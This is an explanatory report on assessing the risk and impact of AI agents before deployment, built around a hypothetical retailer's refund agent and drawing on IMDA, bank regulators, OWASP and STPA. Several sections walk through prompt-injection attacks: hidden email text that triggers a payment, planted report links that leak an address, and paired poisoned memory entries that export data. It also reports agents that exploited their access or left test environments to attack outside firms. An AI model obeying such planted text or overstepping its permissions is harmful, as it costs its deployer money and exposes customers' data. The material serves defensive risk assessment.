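# Assessing the risk and impact of AI agents before deployment, and whether they can be insured

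## What agentic AI is and how risk and impact are usually assessed

An AI agent, also called an agentic AI system, is a language model in software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a database or a payment service. Companies use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers, and some are considering them for decisions that move money. An organisation that puts an agent to use (its deployer) has reason to assess the risk and impact beforehand, which means working out what could go wrong, how often, how badly and for whom. If the deployer wants an insurer to cover part of any loss, the insurer has to answer much the same questions before it can set a price.

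The usual methods for assessing risk and impact are older than language models. They suit machinery and statistical forecasts, where an assessor can inspect the system, look up its record and expect future results to resemble past ones. These conditions hold less well for agents, to a degree that depends on what the deployer lets them do.

### The agent's loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, divides an agent into three parts. The model does the planning. The harness is the software around the model that turns its output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as input. The scaffold is further software that supplies tools, memory and other services. Most deployers do not train the model; they build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company usually supplies.

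In a hypothetical case, an online retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model plans to find the order, check it against the refund policy and decide whether to give a refund. The harness queries the order database and adds the record to the text the model is working from. The record shows two kettles, but the customer mentioned one, so the agent asks the customer about it. The agent waits for the reply before it calls the payment service, checks the confirmation and closes the case. No programmer wrote the extra step of asking about the second kettle. A run is one such attempt at a task, from instruction to finish, and the same complaint from another customer may produce a run with different steps.

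Reid and colleagues use "plan" to describe output that we would associate with planning if a person had produced it. They make no claim about understanding or intent. An assessor can still use this definition, because which payment goes out is what matters for a refund.

Unlike an agent, a chatbot only produces text and leaves any action to the reader. It can misstate a refund policy, which can be costly, but it cannot send the money itself. A fixed automated workflow does act, and it may call a language model at one of its steps, for example to sort complaints into categories, but a programmer has set the order of the steps in advance. Reid and colleagues do not count a system as an agent unless it has a loop.

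The boundary is less clear in practice. Self-driving cars and chess engines also have loops, as the same study points out, but agents that run on language models differ in being general-purpose. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes guidance for companies that deploy agents, and its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges at the start that there is no agreed definition. According to IMDA, most business deployments combine fixed rules with some autonomy. They vary in action space (everything the agent can do, given its tools and permissions) and in autonomy (how far it decides its own steps without human approval).

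Companies tend to be cautious with customer-facing agents. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that these agents mostly did narrow, high-volume jobs, using a procedures handbook to answer queries and refusing when they found no relevant source. The retailer's refund agent goes further because it can pay money out.

### The standard procedure

A conventional assessment has five steps, and a forklift truck in the retailer's warehouse shows them better than any software would.

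1. Define the activity: what the truck does, where, and who works near it.
2. List the hazards, meaning the ways it could come to cause harm. It might hit a worker or drop a pallet.
3. Rate each hazard for likelihood and severity.
4. Add safeguards and rate again.
5. Accept or reject the residual risk, the risk left once the safeguards are in place.

Suppose the records of similar warehouses point to one collision every four years, at an average cost of $60,000. The expected loss is frequency times cost:

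1/4 × $60,000 = $15,000 a year.

A speed limiter and a marked walkway reduce this to one $30,000 collision every ten years, or an average of $3,000 a year. The managers then decide whether the truck is worth that much. If it is not, they add more safeguards or do without it.

Expected loss alone can mislead. A disaster that costs $15 million and happens once in a thousand years also comes to $15,000 a year, but a firm that could easily absorb the cost of the collisions might not survive the disaster. Assessors therefore usually keep likelihood and severity separate, often as the two axes of a grid, and treat the worst corner differently regardless of the expected loss.

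Reid and colleagues divide safeguards into prevention controls, which act before a failure, and recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit its consequences. The speed limiter is a prevention control, and a trained first-aider nearby is a recovery control. Assurance activities check that both kinds work. How much control and assurance a system needs depends on its use. Where the possible harm is minor, a deployer may reasonably accept a higher failure rate with fewer controls, so the same fault can call for quite different safeguards in two deployments.

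ISO 31000, an international standard, is the best-known general description of the steps in assessing risk. It applies to organisations of any kind and defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives.

### Harm to the organisation and harm to everyone else

The objectives in that definition are the organisation's own. This is the main way a risk assessment differs from an impact assessment, which works out who a system affects and how, including people who have no stake in the organisation's success.

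If the refund agent wrongly turns down a valid claim, the mistake looks like a small saving in the retailer's accounts, at least until complaints or a regulator arrive. The customer loses money, and perhaps a serious amount for someone who is short of it. A risk assessment that counted only the retailer's losses would almost always rate wrongful payments as worse than wrongful refusals. Harm to customers tends to hurt the company eventually, through lawsuits or lost business, but these losses come late and reflect only part of the harm. If a customer gives up without complaining, the harm may never appear in the company's figures.

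Several standards, frameworks and laws address harm to people and society. ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 standard, explains how to assess the effects an AI system may have on individuals, groups and society. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It covers harm to people as well as to organisations, and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. European data protection law requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in ways likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The EU's AI Act also requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

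### What the procedure takes for granted

Assessment looks easy in the forklift example because four assumptions hold that assessors seldom write down. Each of these assumptions is less reliable for an AI agent.

- The assessor can list its activities in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, partly in response to what it reads on the way.
- Its behaviour is stable. An agent may treat the same request differently on two occasions, and the supplier may change the foundation model underneath it.
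- Parts that pass their tests separately stay safe together. A tool for reading customers' messages and a tool for paying refunds may each work perfectly, yet together they let text that somebody planted in a message trigger a payment (prompt injection).
- Past records show how often it fails. Agents have short records, and a record from last year's model may say little about this year's.

IMDA accepts that organisations cannot anticipate every risk upfront, and it recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring. This is sensible advice, but it changes the purpose of an assessment before deployment, because some hazards will appear only once the system is live.

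The evidence on stability and failure frequency comes largely from the same observations. Reid and colleagues report that language-model agents fabricate answers, lose track of a task over long contexts, react to small changes in wording and misstate their own confidence, and that researchers still have trouble characterising these faults. For single agents, they write, there is often no consensus even on how to estimate how often a failure occurs. This makes the third step of the procedure difficult, because it requires that estimate.

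Their argument about parts and wholes mainly concerns groups of agents. When several agents interact, the group can fail even if each agent seems sound on its own, so the assessor has to examine the whole system. The argument doesn't directly apply to the refund agent, which works alone, but the prompt-injection case suggests that a weaker form of the problem exists between a single agent's tools.

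A sceptic could argue that none of this is new, since the retailer cannot list everything a human refund clerk will do either. Clerks also have bad days, fall for tricks and arrive with no accident record, yet shops employ them. Reid and colleagues accept much of this argument. Firms have long managed imperfect staff by giving each role the fewest permissions it needs, preventing anyone from both starting and approving an important action, and keeping audit trails. They can extend all of these controls to agents.

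The comparison also fails in other ways. Agents work so fast that a fault can spread before anyone steps in, and fear of dismissal does not restrain them. Thousands of copies of one agent can also all make the same mistake. This last difference seems the most damaging, because large organisations normally rely on their employees making different mistakes. The sceptic is still right that the old procedure works well for the narrowest systems, such as an agent that can only look up orders and draft replies for a clerk to approve. It works much less well for an agent that can pay refunds unsupervised.

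### A gap in the bank regulators' guidance

US banks have worked under formal guidance on the risks of their models since 2011, so banking is a good place to see how well an established form of the procedure works for agents. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation revised that guidance. The Federal Reserve issued the text as letter SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models in anti-money-laundering systems, SR 21-8. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a handbook booklet on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

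The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) relies on most of the assumptions above. Under the guidance, development generally begins with a clear statement of the model's purpose, and validation normally comes before first use. Testers may try the model on data from outside its development sample or from another period, and they later compare its outputs with actual outcomes. This works well for a credit score, because the bank can check predicted defaults against whether borrowers repaid. The regulators also recognize that models interact and change, so they ask banks to consider those interactions and to keep monitoring the models.

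A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion has some logic beyond caution, because the guidance defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. An agent that issues a refund takes an action and produces no estimate to compare with the outcome.

Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the right controls for any tool the guidance leaves out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that agents remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general, but the guidance doesn't give banks a method for assessing them. Even for the models it does cover, the guidance is not binding, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

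Meanwhile, banks have been moving towards the technology that the guidance omits. The OCC's spring 2026 risk report, as quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), said banks might extend generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions" and listed validation as an unresolved problem. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing a Reuters report, says that by June examiners had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations.

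In April the three agencies also promised a request for information on model risk, covering agentic AI in particular, "in the near future", but it does not seem to have appeared. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) list no such request up to 2 December, and the OCC's *2026 News Releases* (2026) list none up to 4 December. The agencies planned to issue it together, so the other two are unlikely to have released it without the OCC.

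Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that in September the umbrella group of state bank regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. On 4 November the OCC followed with a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency it is given and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication counts for less, so a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting.

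That is a better starting point for agents than the definition in the April guidance, because it looks at what the system can do. But according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the framework creates no new expectations or requirements for banks. It suggests, among other things, that a bank write down what the agent is for, what it is not for, which data and systems it may reach and what actions it could take, both before deployment and again after any material change.

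## Deciding what is being assessed

The first step in assessing an agent is to draw a boundary around it and write down what falls inside. An agent's boundary is harder to see than a forklift truck's, because its model may run on a supplier's computers while its tools access databases and payment systems elsewhere.

The retailer's refund agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, updates records and pays refunds of up to £200 without asking anyone. It passes larger refunds to a member of staff. The agent handles 1,000 cases a day and takes ten steps on each. On an ordinary day its refunds total £30,000, an average of £30 per case.

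### Where the system ends

IMDA lists the working parts of an agent as the model, instructions, memory, planning, tools and the protocols that connect them. Version 1.5 of its framework, published in May 2026, adds the controls that restrict the agent and the logs that record its actions. An assessor also has to look past the tools to the systems behind them. For the refund agent, the boundary takes in:

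- the foundation model, including which version
- the instructions, including the refund policy
- any memory the agent keeps between cases
- the tools for email, orders, records and payments
- the permissions on each tool
- the order database and payment service that the tools reach
- the points at which a member of staff has to approve something.

Permissions are easy to overlook. For example, a tool for looking up orders may use a login that can also delete them.

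Nannini, Smith and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that a provider should focus less on classifying an agent's architecture than on making an exhaustive inventory of its external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. They also show why the inventory should include the agent's purpose. A customer-service agent that processes refunds mainly triggers transparency and data protection duties, but it becomes high-risk under the EU's AI Act if the company builds it into credit or insurance decisions. If a retailer let its refund agent decide who may pay by instalments, the legal position could change even though the software had hardly changed.

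Sources that an agent only reads also belong on the list. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework, recommends cataloguing what the agent can reach at each phase of its loop. For the refund agent, this adds the inbox, where anyone can put text.

Some of that text will come from other agents. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may believe it governs its whole system even though a customer has connected their own agent. The retailer can't inspect or configure that agent, so it has to treat its messages as untrusted and include failures between agents in the hazards it assesses.

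### Action space and autonomy

Two agents built on the same model can differ in what they are able to do (their action space) and in how much they decide for themselves (their autonomy). These are separate scales, and an assessor who merges them into a single judgment of how "agentic" a system is will misjudge some systems badly.

An agent's tools and permissions determine its action space. The action space grows when the agent can write to a system as well as read from it, or can reach beyond a sealed test environment to the company's own systems and then to other people's. Autonomy depends on how the company configures the agent. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, gives the example of voice assistants such as Siri, which ask the user for input at most steps. Coding agents can carry out many steps from a single prompt.

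An agent may therefore score high on one scale and low on the other. IMDA gives two software agents as examples. The first can browse the web and change files but needs human approval at every step or has to follow a fixed procedure. The second can search and read any file by itself but cannot change anything. The main protection is the approver for the first agent and the lack of write access for the second.

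IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

1. The agent proposes and a human operates. A person reviews and approves every action.
2. The agent and a human collaborate. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
3. The agent operates and a human approves. Approval is necessary only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.
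4. The agent operates and a human observes. The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

The £200 threshold puts the refund agent at level 3. This understates its autonomy for most of its work, because it issues a £30 refund without approval, as a level 4 agent would. Using the risk assessment template in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the retailer would instead record a separate autonomy level for each class of task, with level 4 for small refunds and level 2 for large ones.

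IMDA also lists payments among the irreversible actions that should have a human checkpoint. The retailer does not follow this advice for small sums, because having people check 1,000 cases a day would remove much of the reason for using an agent. That may be a reasonable trade-off, but the assessor should record it as the retailer's choice.

A limit reduces the action space only if software enforces it. If the agent's instructions limit refunds to £200 but the payment service would accept £5,000, a £5,000 refund is still within the action space, however unlikely. IMDA recommends using access controls to make forbidden actions impossible, rather than relying on prompts to prevent them.

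### What raises the impact and the likelihood

Once the boundary is clear, assessors can apply the ten factors in IMDA's framework to judge whether a use is suitable for an agent. Five factors concern the impact of a failure, and the other five concern its likelihood.

| Factor | What raises the risk | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Impact: domain and use | Little tolerance for error; critical processes depend on the agent | Pays out money, in small amounts |
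| Impact: sensitive data | Access to personal or confidential data, especially with lasting memory | Reads customers' emails and orders |
| Impact: external systems | The agent could leak data to them or overload them | Connects to email and a payment service |
| Impact: scope of actions | Writing as well as reading; a wide range of actions | Changes records and pays, with four tools |
| Impact: reversibility | Actions that are hard to undo | Staff can correct a record, but may not recover a refund |
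| Likelihood: autonomy | The agent defines its own workflow | Chooses its steps within a refund policy |
| Likelihood: task complexity | Many steps, or difficult analysis at each | Ten steps, mostly routine |
| Likelihood: external systems | Exposure to untrusted content | Reads email from anyone |
| Likelihood: outside provider | Limited visibility and control | Uses a supplier's model |
| Likelihood: system complexity | Several agents, or feedback loops | One agent |

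External systems appear twice because the agent can do damage outside and outsiders can influence the agent. The framework doesn't weight the ten answers, so they don't add up to a score, and two careful assessors could reach different verdicts from the same table. It works better for comparing designs. For example, a version of the refund agent that only drafted replies would improve on scope and reversibility and stay the same on most other rows.

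Assessing the table one row at a time can also miss prompt injection, which needs both the emails and the payments. An assessor should look for risky pairs of rows as well as risky single rows.

### Activities that nobody can list

So far the job resembles an ordinary assessment with a longer inventory. It becomes harder when the assessor has to sign off, because the standard procedure needs a list of activities. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute write that the activities of an agent with a broad scope are "by construction, not enumerable". They report that many agents never get past the experimental stage because assessors won't authorise behaviour they cannot characterise.

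Even the refund agent shows the problem. If each of its ten steps uses one of its four tools, the number of possible sequences is

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576.

This count leaves out what the agent writes in each email and which order it opens. Most of these sequences are pointless and many are harmless, but no one will read a million of them to find out which.

An assessor can still follow the advice to make an exhaustive inventory if the agent's tools are narrow. The assessor cannot list what the refund agent will do, but can list its four tools and the most that each allows. If the payment service rejects a £300 refund, the agent cannot issue it, whatever sequence of actions it takes. Such limits restrict the harm from each action without requiring the assessor to predict the agent's actions, but they do little to prevent harm that builds up over many permitted actions. An inventory of general-purpose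 tools is of little use, because an entry such as "uses a web browser" covers nearly everything.

Reid and colleagues describe three ways of dealing with the difficulty. Companies normally choose the one that limits what the agent can do until it fits the old method. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed the people behind 86 systems in production or pilot use for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Sixteen of the 20 teams had set the order of the main tasks in advance, and 68% of the surveyed agents ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints, and it did so in a sealed test environment. *From Assistance to Agency* (2026) describes a similar pattern in software delivery, where most so-called agents write a patch and leave people to decide whether to use it.

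Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for agents in general or for late 2026. Their interviews are more useful because they explain the pattern. Teams deliberately gave up capability to get control.

Narrowing an agent gives up the flexibility that made it attractive. If the retailer fixed every step, the agent might never ask about the second kettle. An agent narrowed far enough becomes an ordinary workflow with a language model inside it. That is the right choice for some jobs, as IMDA says, but it rules out general-purpose assistants.

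Another option is to leave the agent's scope broad and have a person approve each plan before the agent carries it out. The assessor then doesn't have to imagine every possible activity. IMDA suggests that reviewers should be able to edit a plan as well as accept or reject it. Approving plans makes sense for long, infrequent jobs such as moving a company's records to a new database. It suits refunds poorly, because reviewing 1,000 plans a day at one minute each would take nearly 17 hours of staff time, and people who approve that many soon stop reading them properly.

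A deeper problem is that an agent isn't bound by its plan, so the run may differ from what the reviewer saw. Reid and colleagues describe a technique that could help, though they propose it for protecting private data. The agent writes its plan as a script, and separate software runs it, blocking any forbidden flow of data. A reviewer could then approve the actual instructions. However, the run can only deal with surprises that the script already allows for.

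The retailer could also treat the agent as it would an apprentice. At first the agent would draft refunds for a clerk to approve, then pay small ones without approval, and later work up to refunds of £200. The retailer would gather evidence from real work and would not have to decide everything at once, but the agent's early mistakes would harm some real customers.

Reid and colleagues object that a firm can hold an apprentice to account but not an agent, a difference that also weakened the comparison with a refund clerk. They are right about incentives, but the evidence still has some value. Firms trust forklifts because of their record, even though a forklift can't be held to account. But the retailer does need a person to answer for the agent's mistakes.

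A more practical weakness is that the record may not carry over when the supplier changes the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes this point more strongly about agents that improve themselves, which assessors will have to treat as continually changing. The record also depends on the scope in which the agent earned it, so a year of handling £30 refunds well is weak evidence that the agent will handle £2,000 refunds well. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) argues that tests show how an agent behaves under test but do not settle whether there is enough evidence to deploy it within a defined operating scope.

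The refund agent probably needs some of all three. Narrowing has to come first because only it limits losses before any evidence exists and without a reviewer's attention. Staff can approve proposals above £200, which are few enough for them to read, and the retailer can raise the threshold later if the record supports it.

### How scope slips

A boundary is useful only while it matches the system. That match is hardest to maintain for computer-use agents, because they click and type on an ordinary screen as a person would. IMDA notes that such an agent can take any action a human could take with a computer and browser, without a specifically defined tool for each. If the retailer's developers replaced the order tool with a browser logged in to the staff website, the system inventory would be shorter even though the agent could take far more actions.

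Developers are moving in this direction. Stein classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools and tracked downloads where data existed. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools such as browser control rose from 41% to 50%. These figures count installations, and Stein cautions that they may mostly reflect what developers try out. About 90% of downloads were for software and IT work. The figures are compatible with the narrow systems that Pan and colleagues found, but suggest that assessors will see more requests to assess broad ones.

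The action space can also grow while an agent is running. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used prompt injection to make an agent create a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker's bot. No one had approved that connection, because it didn't exist before deployment. An allowlist, which blocks every connection except the named ones, prevents this more reliably than an instruction to be careful. Agents may eventually build their own tools while running, which would soon make any tool list from before deployment out of date.

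Other agents go unassessed because no one knows they are there. IMDA calls their uncontrolled spread "agent sprawl" and recommends a central register in which each agent has its own identity and a person or department responsible for it. Reid and colleagues observe that suppliers are adding agent functions to everyday office software by default, so a company may acquire an agent through a routine update, without its staff building anything. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, confines such functions to the supplier's own product unless it decides otherwise. This limits what an overlooked agent can reach.

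### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a real product that raises most of these problems. It is an open-source personal assistant that people instruct through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and it can read files, draft emails, run code and handle customer enquiries. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) applies the framework to OpenClaw, drawing on the experience of Singapore's government agencies and several companies.

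By default, OpenClaw inherits the privileges of the user account that installs it, so what it can do depends on who installed it. On an administrator's laptop, it can access whatever the administrator can open, along with the passwords and access keys it stores to do its work. In a shared Slack channel, it may take instructions from any participant. The risk therefore depends on the account and the channel, which an assessor would miss by studying only the program.

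Users can extend OpenClaw with "skills", files of instructions they download from public marketplaces. Koi Security, a company that scans for malicious software, found 341 malicious skills on one marketplace on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Each skill a user adds changes the system after any assessment has ended.

If an agent has memory, the assessment also has to cover how instructions stored earlier can affect later tasks. IMDA describes an attack that uses two stored instructions, each of which looks harmless by itself. One tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares financial reports. The other, added separately, tells it to export any such collection to an outside backup. The next time the agent prepares a financial report, it sends the company's data to the attacker.

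Most of IMDA's advice is about limiting what an agent can reach and do, and enforcing those limits. It suggests using several agents with narrow roles instead of one powerful agent, running them on a separate device or cloud machine, and giving them accounts with only the privileges they need. An agent should not be able to access its own off switch or logs. Low-risk tasks can run automatically, but high-stakes or irreversible ones should wait for approval that is enforced by software, because an agent may "forget" an instruction to ask.

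The case study collects practical experience and doesn't measure how often these failures happen. OpenClaw's developers have fixed many faults since its release, but better code won't remove the harder problem. A personal assistant is helpful because it has broad access, so users have to trade some safety for usefulness. IMDA asks them to make this trade-off deliberately instead of accepting the permissive default settings.

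### The refund agent's scope statement

The retailer can now write a scope statement that sets the boundary of the assessment. A good one is short enough for a manager to read and exact enough for an engineer to check.

- Purpose: to decide refund requests on the retailer's own orders and pay those that meet the refund policy. The agent makes no decisions about credit or insurance.
- Model and instructions: a named version of a supplier's foundation model, with the refund policy in its instructions.
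- Memory: the current case only.
- Can read: customers' emails and order records. The retailer treats every email as untrusted, whether a person or another agent wrote it.
- Can do: reply to the customer, update records and pay refunds of up to £200 each. The payment service rejects anything larger unless a member of staff has approved it.
- Cannot do: browse the web, run code, add tools or start other agents. Access controls enforce this.
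- Human involvement: staff approve refunds above £200 beforehand and audit a sample of smaller ones afterwards.
- Expected use: 1,000 cases a day, ten steps each, with refunds totalling £30,000.
- People affected: customers, including those the agent refuses, and the staff who take over its cases.
- Responsible person: a named manager, who must reopen the assessment if the model, tools, permissions or limits change.

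The *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* template would find a gap here. It asks for limits on steps, spending and time, and the retailer has set only one, on the size of a single refund. The £30,000 is an expectation, and no software enforces it. Even with just one refund per case, the statement would allow

1,000 × £200 = £200,000 a day,

nearly seven times the usual total, without the agent once leaving its approved scope.

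## Finding what can go wrong across many steps

The scope statement limits what the refund agent may do, and the assessor must find the ways it could cause harm within those limits. An agent's failures often build up over several steps, each of which can look reasonable on its own, whereas most forklift hazards are single events, such as a collision or a falling pallet. Four mechanisms explain many of these multi-step failures, and a method for finding hazards is only useful if it reveals them.

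### Mistakes that later steps inherit

Suppose a customer reports a broken kettle and gives no order number. The agent searches by surname and opens the order of a different customer with the same surname. It checks that order against the refund policy, works out the price of the item, refunds it to the card on the order, updates the record and emails a confirmation. The agent made one mistake, near the start, and carried out every later step correctly on the wrong order.

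A mistake can affect later steps because the result of each step stays in the text the model works from. Nothing in that text reliably separates verified facts from the agent's earlier mistakes.

A later checking step may not help much. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak in which one agent planned, a second carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. This is a reason to examine the refund agent's first few steps most closely, especially how it matches an email to an order.

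### Misread instructions

People who write instructions usually leave out what they think is obvious. The model fills the gap with one possible reading, and the agent acts on it without mentioning that there was another. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "plan my day efficiently". The agent cancels a doctor's appointment and some family events because they don't count towards productivity.

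The retailer's policy might read "refund the order if an item arrives broken". The retailer means the price of the broken item, but an agent that takes the sentence literally would refund both kettles in an order when only one is broken. A new clerk could make the same mistake, but a colleague would probably soon point it out. The agent would repeat it in every similar case until somebody noticed, which could take a while because each refund matches the policy as written.

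### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same stream of text. Developers mark which text comes from the retailer and which from a customer, and train models to give the retailer's text priority. But the model has no firm barrier between the two like the one that lets a well-built database treat a customer's words purely as data. Anyone who can get the agent to read their text can therefore try to give it instructions.

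With the refund agent, an attack could go like this:

1. The attacker sends an ordinary complaint with an extra line in white text on a white background. The line tells the refund system that a manager has approved the claim and that it should pay £200.
2. The agent's email tool fetches the message, and the harness adds it to the text the model is working from.
3. The model treats the line as an instruction and produces a request to pay £200.
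4. The harness sends the request using the agent's own login. The payment service sees a valid request from an approved account, within the limit, and pays.

The attacker never broke into anything, and every tool did its job.

An agent without a payment tool can still do damage this way. Ghosh and colleagues tested planted text that told a research assistant to add an image link containing the user's email address to its report. When someone opens such a report, their software may fetch the image from the attacker's server, which sends the attacker the email address. In one run, the assistant filled in the details and put the links in their own section, titled "Essential Instructions for Report Rendering".

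### Harm through proper access

An agent can also cause a loss by using access that its owner deliberately gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. No conventional hacker is involved, and the initial access may have been authorised.

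Like prompt injection, this mechanism works through the agent's existing permissions, but it needs no attacker. It is hard to spot because access controls check whether an account may take an action, and rarely whether the action makes sense. The payment service enforces the £200 limit, but it won't detect that a £30 refund is the fifth for the same kettle unless someone has programmed it to check for repeats.

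Some agents have exceeded their permissions. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had left test environments and attacked outside companies.

### Checklists and component reviews

The quickest way to find hazards is to use an existing list. OWASP (2025), an open-source security community, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. The entries include tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a reference page for financial firms, lists others, including goal hijacking, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and the exploitation of people's trust in agents.

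An assessor who spent an hour with this list would find the prompt-injection hazard. The list draws on real incidents, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, so the retailer can learn from other companies' bad experiences. It helps much less with hazards specific to refunds. The list mainly covers security, but an ambiguous refund policy can cost money without any attacker, so an assessor who checked all ten entries could easily overlook the kettles.

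A component review is more thorough. The assessor considers how each component listed in the scope statement could fail, including the model, instructions, memory and tools. For example, the order database might return an outdated record, or the model might make up a clause in the refund policy. Engineers have examined machines this way for decades.

The weakness of reviewing a system's parts is that it tends to find broken parts, while prompt injection can succeed even when no part is broken. Ghosh and colleagues' own ranking suggests that such a review can miss some of the most serious risks. They put errors in choosing or running a single tool in the lowest of three impact groups, and the risks of chaining tools together in the highest.

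### Starting from what the system can do

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, propose going through an agent's capabilities as well as its parts. Their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework comes largely from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. It has the assessor look at three elements:

- the components of each agent: its model, instructions, tools and memory
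- the design of the whole system: how agents connect, what each can access and what the logs record
- the capabilities of the system: the actions it can carry out by itself, such as searching the internet, running code or making payments.

The reasons for basing rules on capabilities rather than tools are mostly practical. Several search tools may do the same thing, while a single connection to a code-hosting service may let an agent both read and change code. A separate set of rules for every tool would soon be out of date. Managers with no technical training can also understand "it can pay customers" and say what worries them about it.

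For each element, the assessor considers three kinds of failure: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The assessor then names the harm that would follow. The organisation keeps the plausible combinations in a shared register, each preferably supported by a study or a real incident. A team with a new agent selects the entries that apply, scores each from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and finds controls for those that reach a threshold. For the refund agent, the team would select the entries for business transactions, official communication and data management, because the agent pays customers, writes to them and updates their records.

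GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* works through the case of a real fact-checking system with six agents. One plans the work, one splits a text into claims, and one picks the claims worth checking. Two search for evidence, on the web and in an internal knowledge base, and the last weighs what they find. The team scored 35 risks for impact and likelihood and set a threshold of three for each. Six risks met both thresholds. The table shows examples of these and of risks that fell short.

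| Risk | Impact × likelihood | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on unreliable sources | 5 × 4 | Kept |
| Prompt injection through websites | 4 × 5 | Kept |
| Made-up content in the findings | 4 × 4 | Kept |
| Early mistakes passed down the line | 3 × 2 | Dropped |
| False facts planted in the knowledge base | 3 × 2 | Dropped |
| Deleting files or database tables | 1 × 1 | Dropped, because access is read-only |

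The method reduced a long list to one a small team could handle, and it recorded a reason for every score. But the six entries are less varied than they look, because four are prompt injection, entering through the model, the tools, websites or stored files.

The team gave early mistakes a low likelihood because the agents could partly check one another's work, and it dropped that risk. After choosing its controls, it reviewed the remaining risk and named three serious concerns. One was largely the risk it had dropped, now called "cascading hallucination", in which false information from an early step passes through the later ones.

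The problem seems to come from scoring each row separately. Made-up content scored 4 × 4 on one row, and the chain of agents that could spread it scored 3 × 2 on another, but no row covered the two together. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that risks from combined capabilities often remain. GovTech found this one in its final review, but a team that stopped after applying the threshold would have missed it.

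The threshold also affects how dangerous an agent appears. In the two hypothetical cases in Khoo and colleagues' paper, 10 of 38 risks remain for a research agent and 25 of 48 for a coding agent. The difference is partly due to what the coding agent can do, but its owner also set a lower likelihood threshold.

Specialists disagree about the scores. Ghosh and colleagues class prompt injection as low impact, while GovTech's team gave it four out of five. Both could be right, since the impact depends on what the agent can do once someone has misled it. This is a good reason to look at an agent's capabilities rather than copy another team's scores.

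### Tracing unsafe actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, deals with combinations more directly. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for complex systems such as aircraft, where an accident can happen even though every part works as designed. The method treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as money going to the wrong person or a customer not getting a refund they are owed.
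2. Draw who or what controls each part of the process, and what information comes back. At the retailer, a manager sets the policy, the agent acts on it, the payment service sends the money, and staff approve large refunds and audit some small ones.
3. Take each action in turn and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out what could lead to the unsafe action, including late, missing or false information.

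The third step uses four standard questions. Here they are for paying a refund:

| When could the action be unsafe? | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when it should | The agent refuses a valid claim |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The agent pays because of planted text |
| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before the customer has answered the question about the second kettle |
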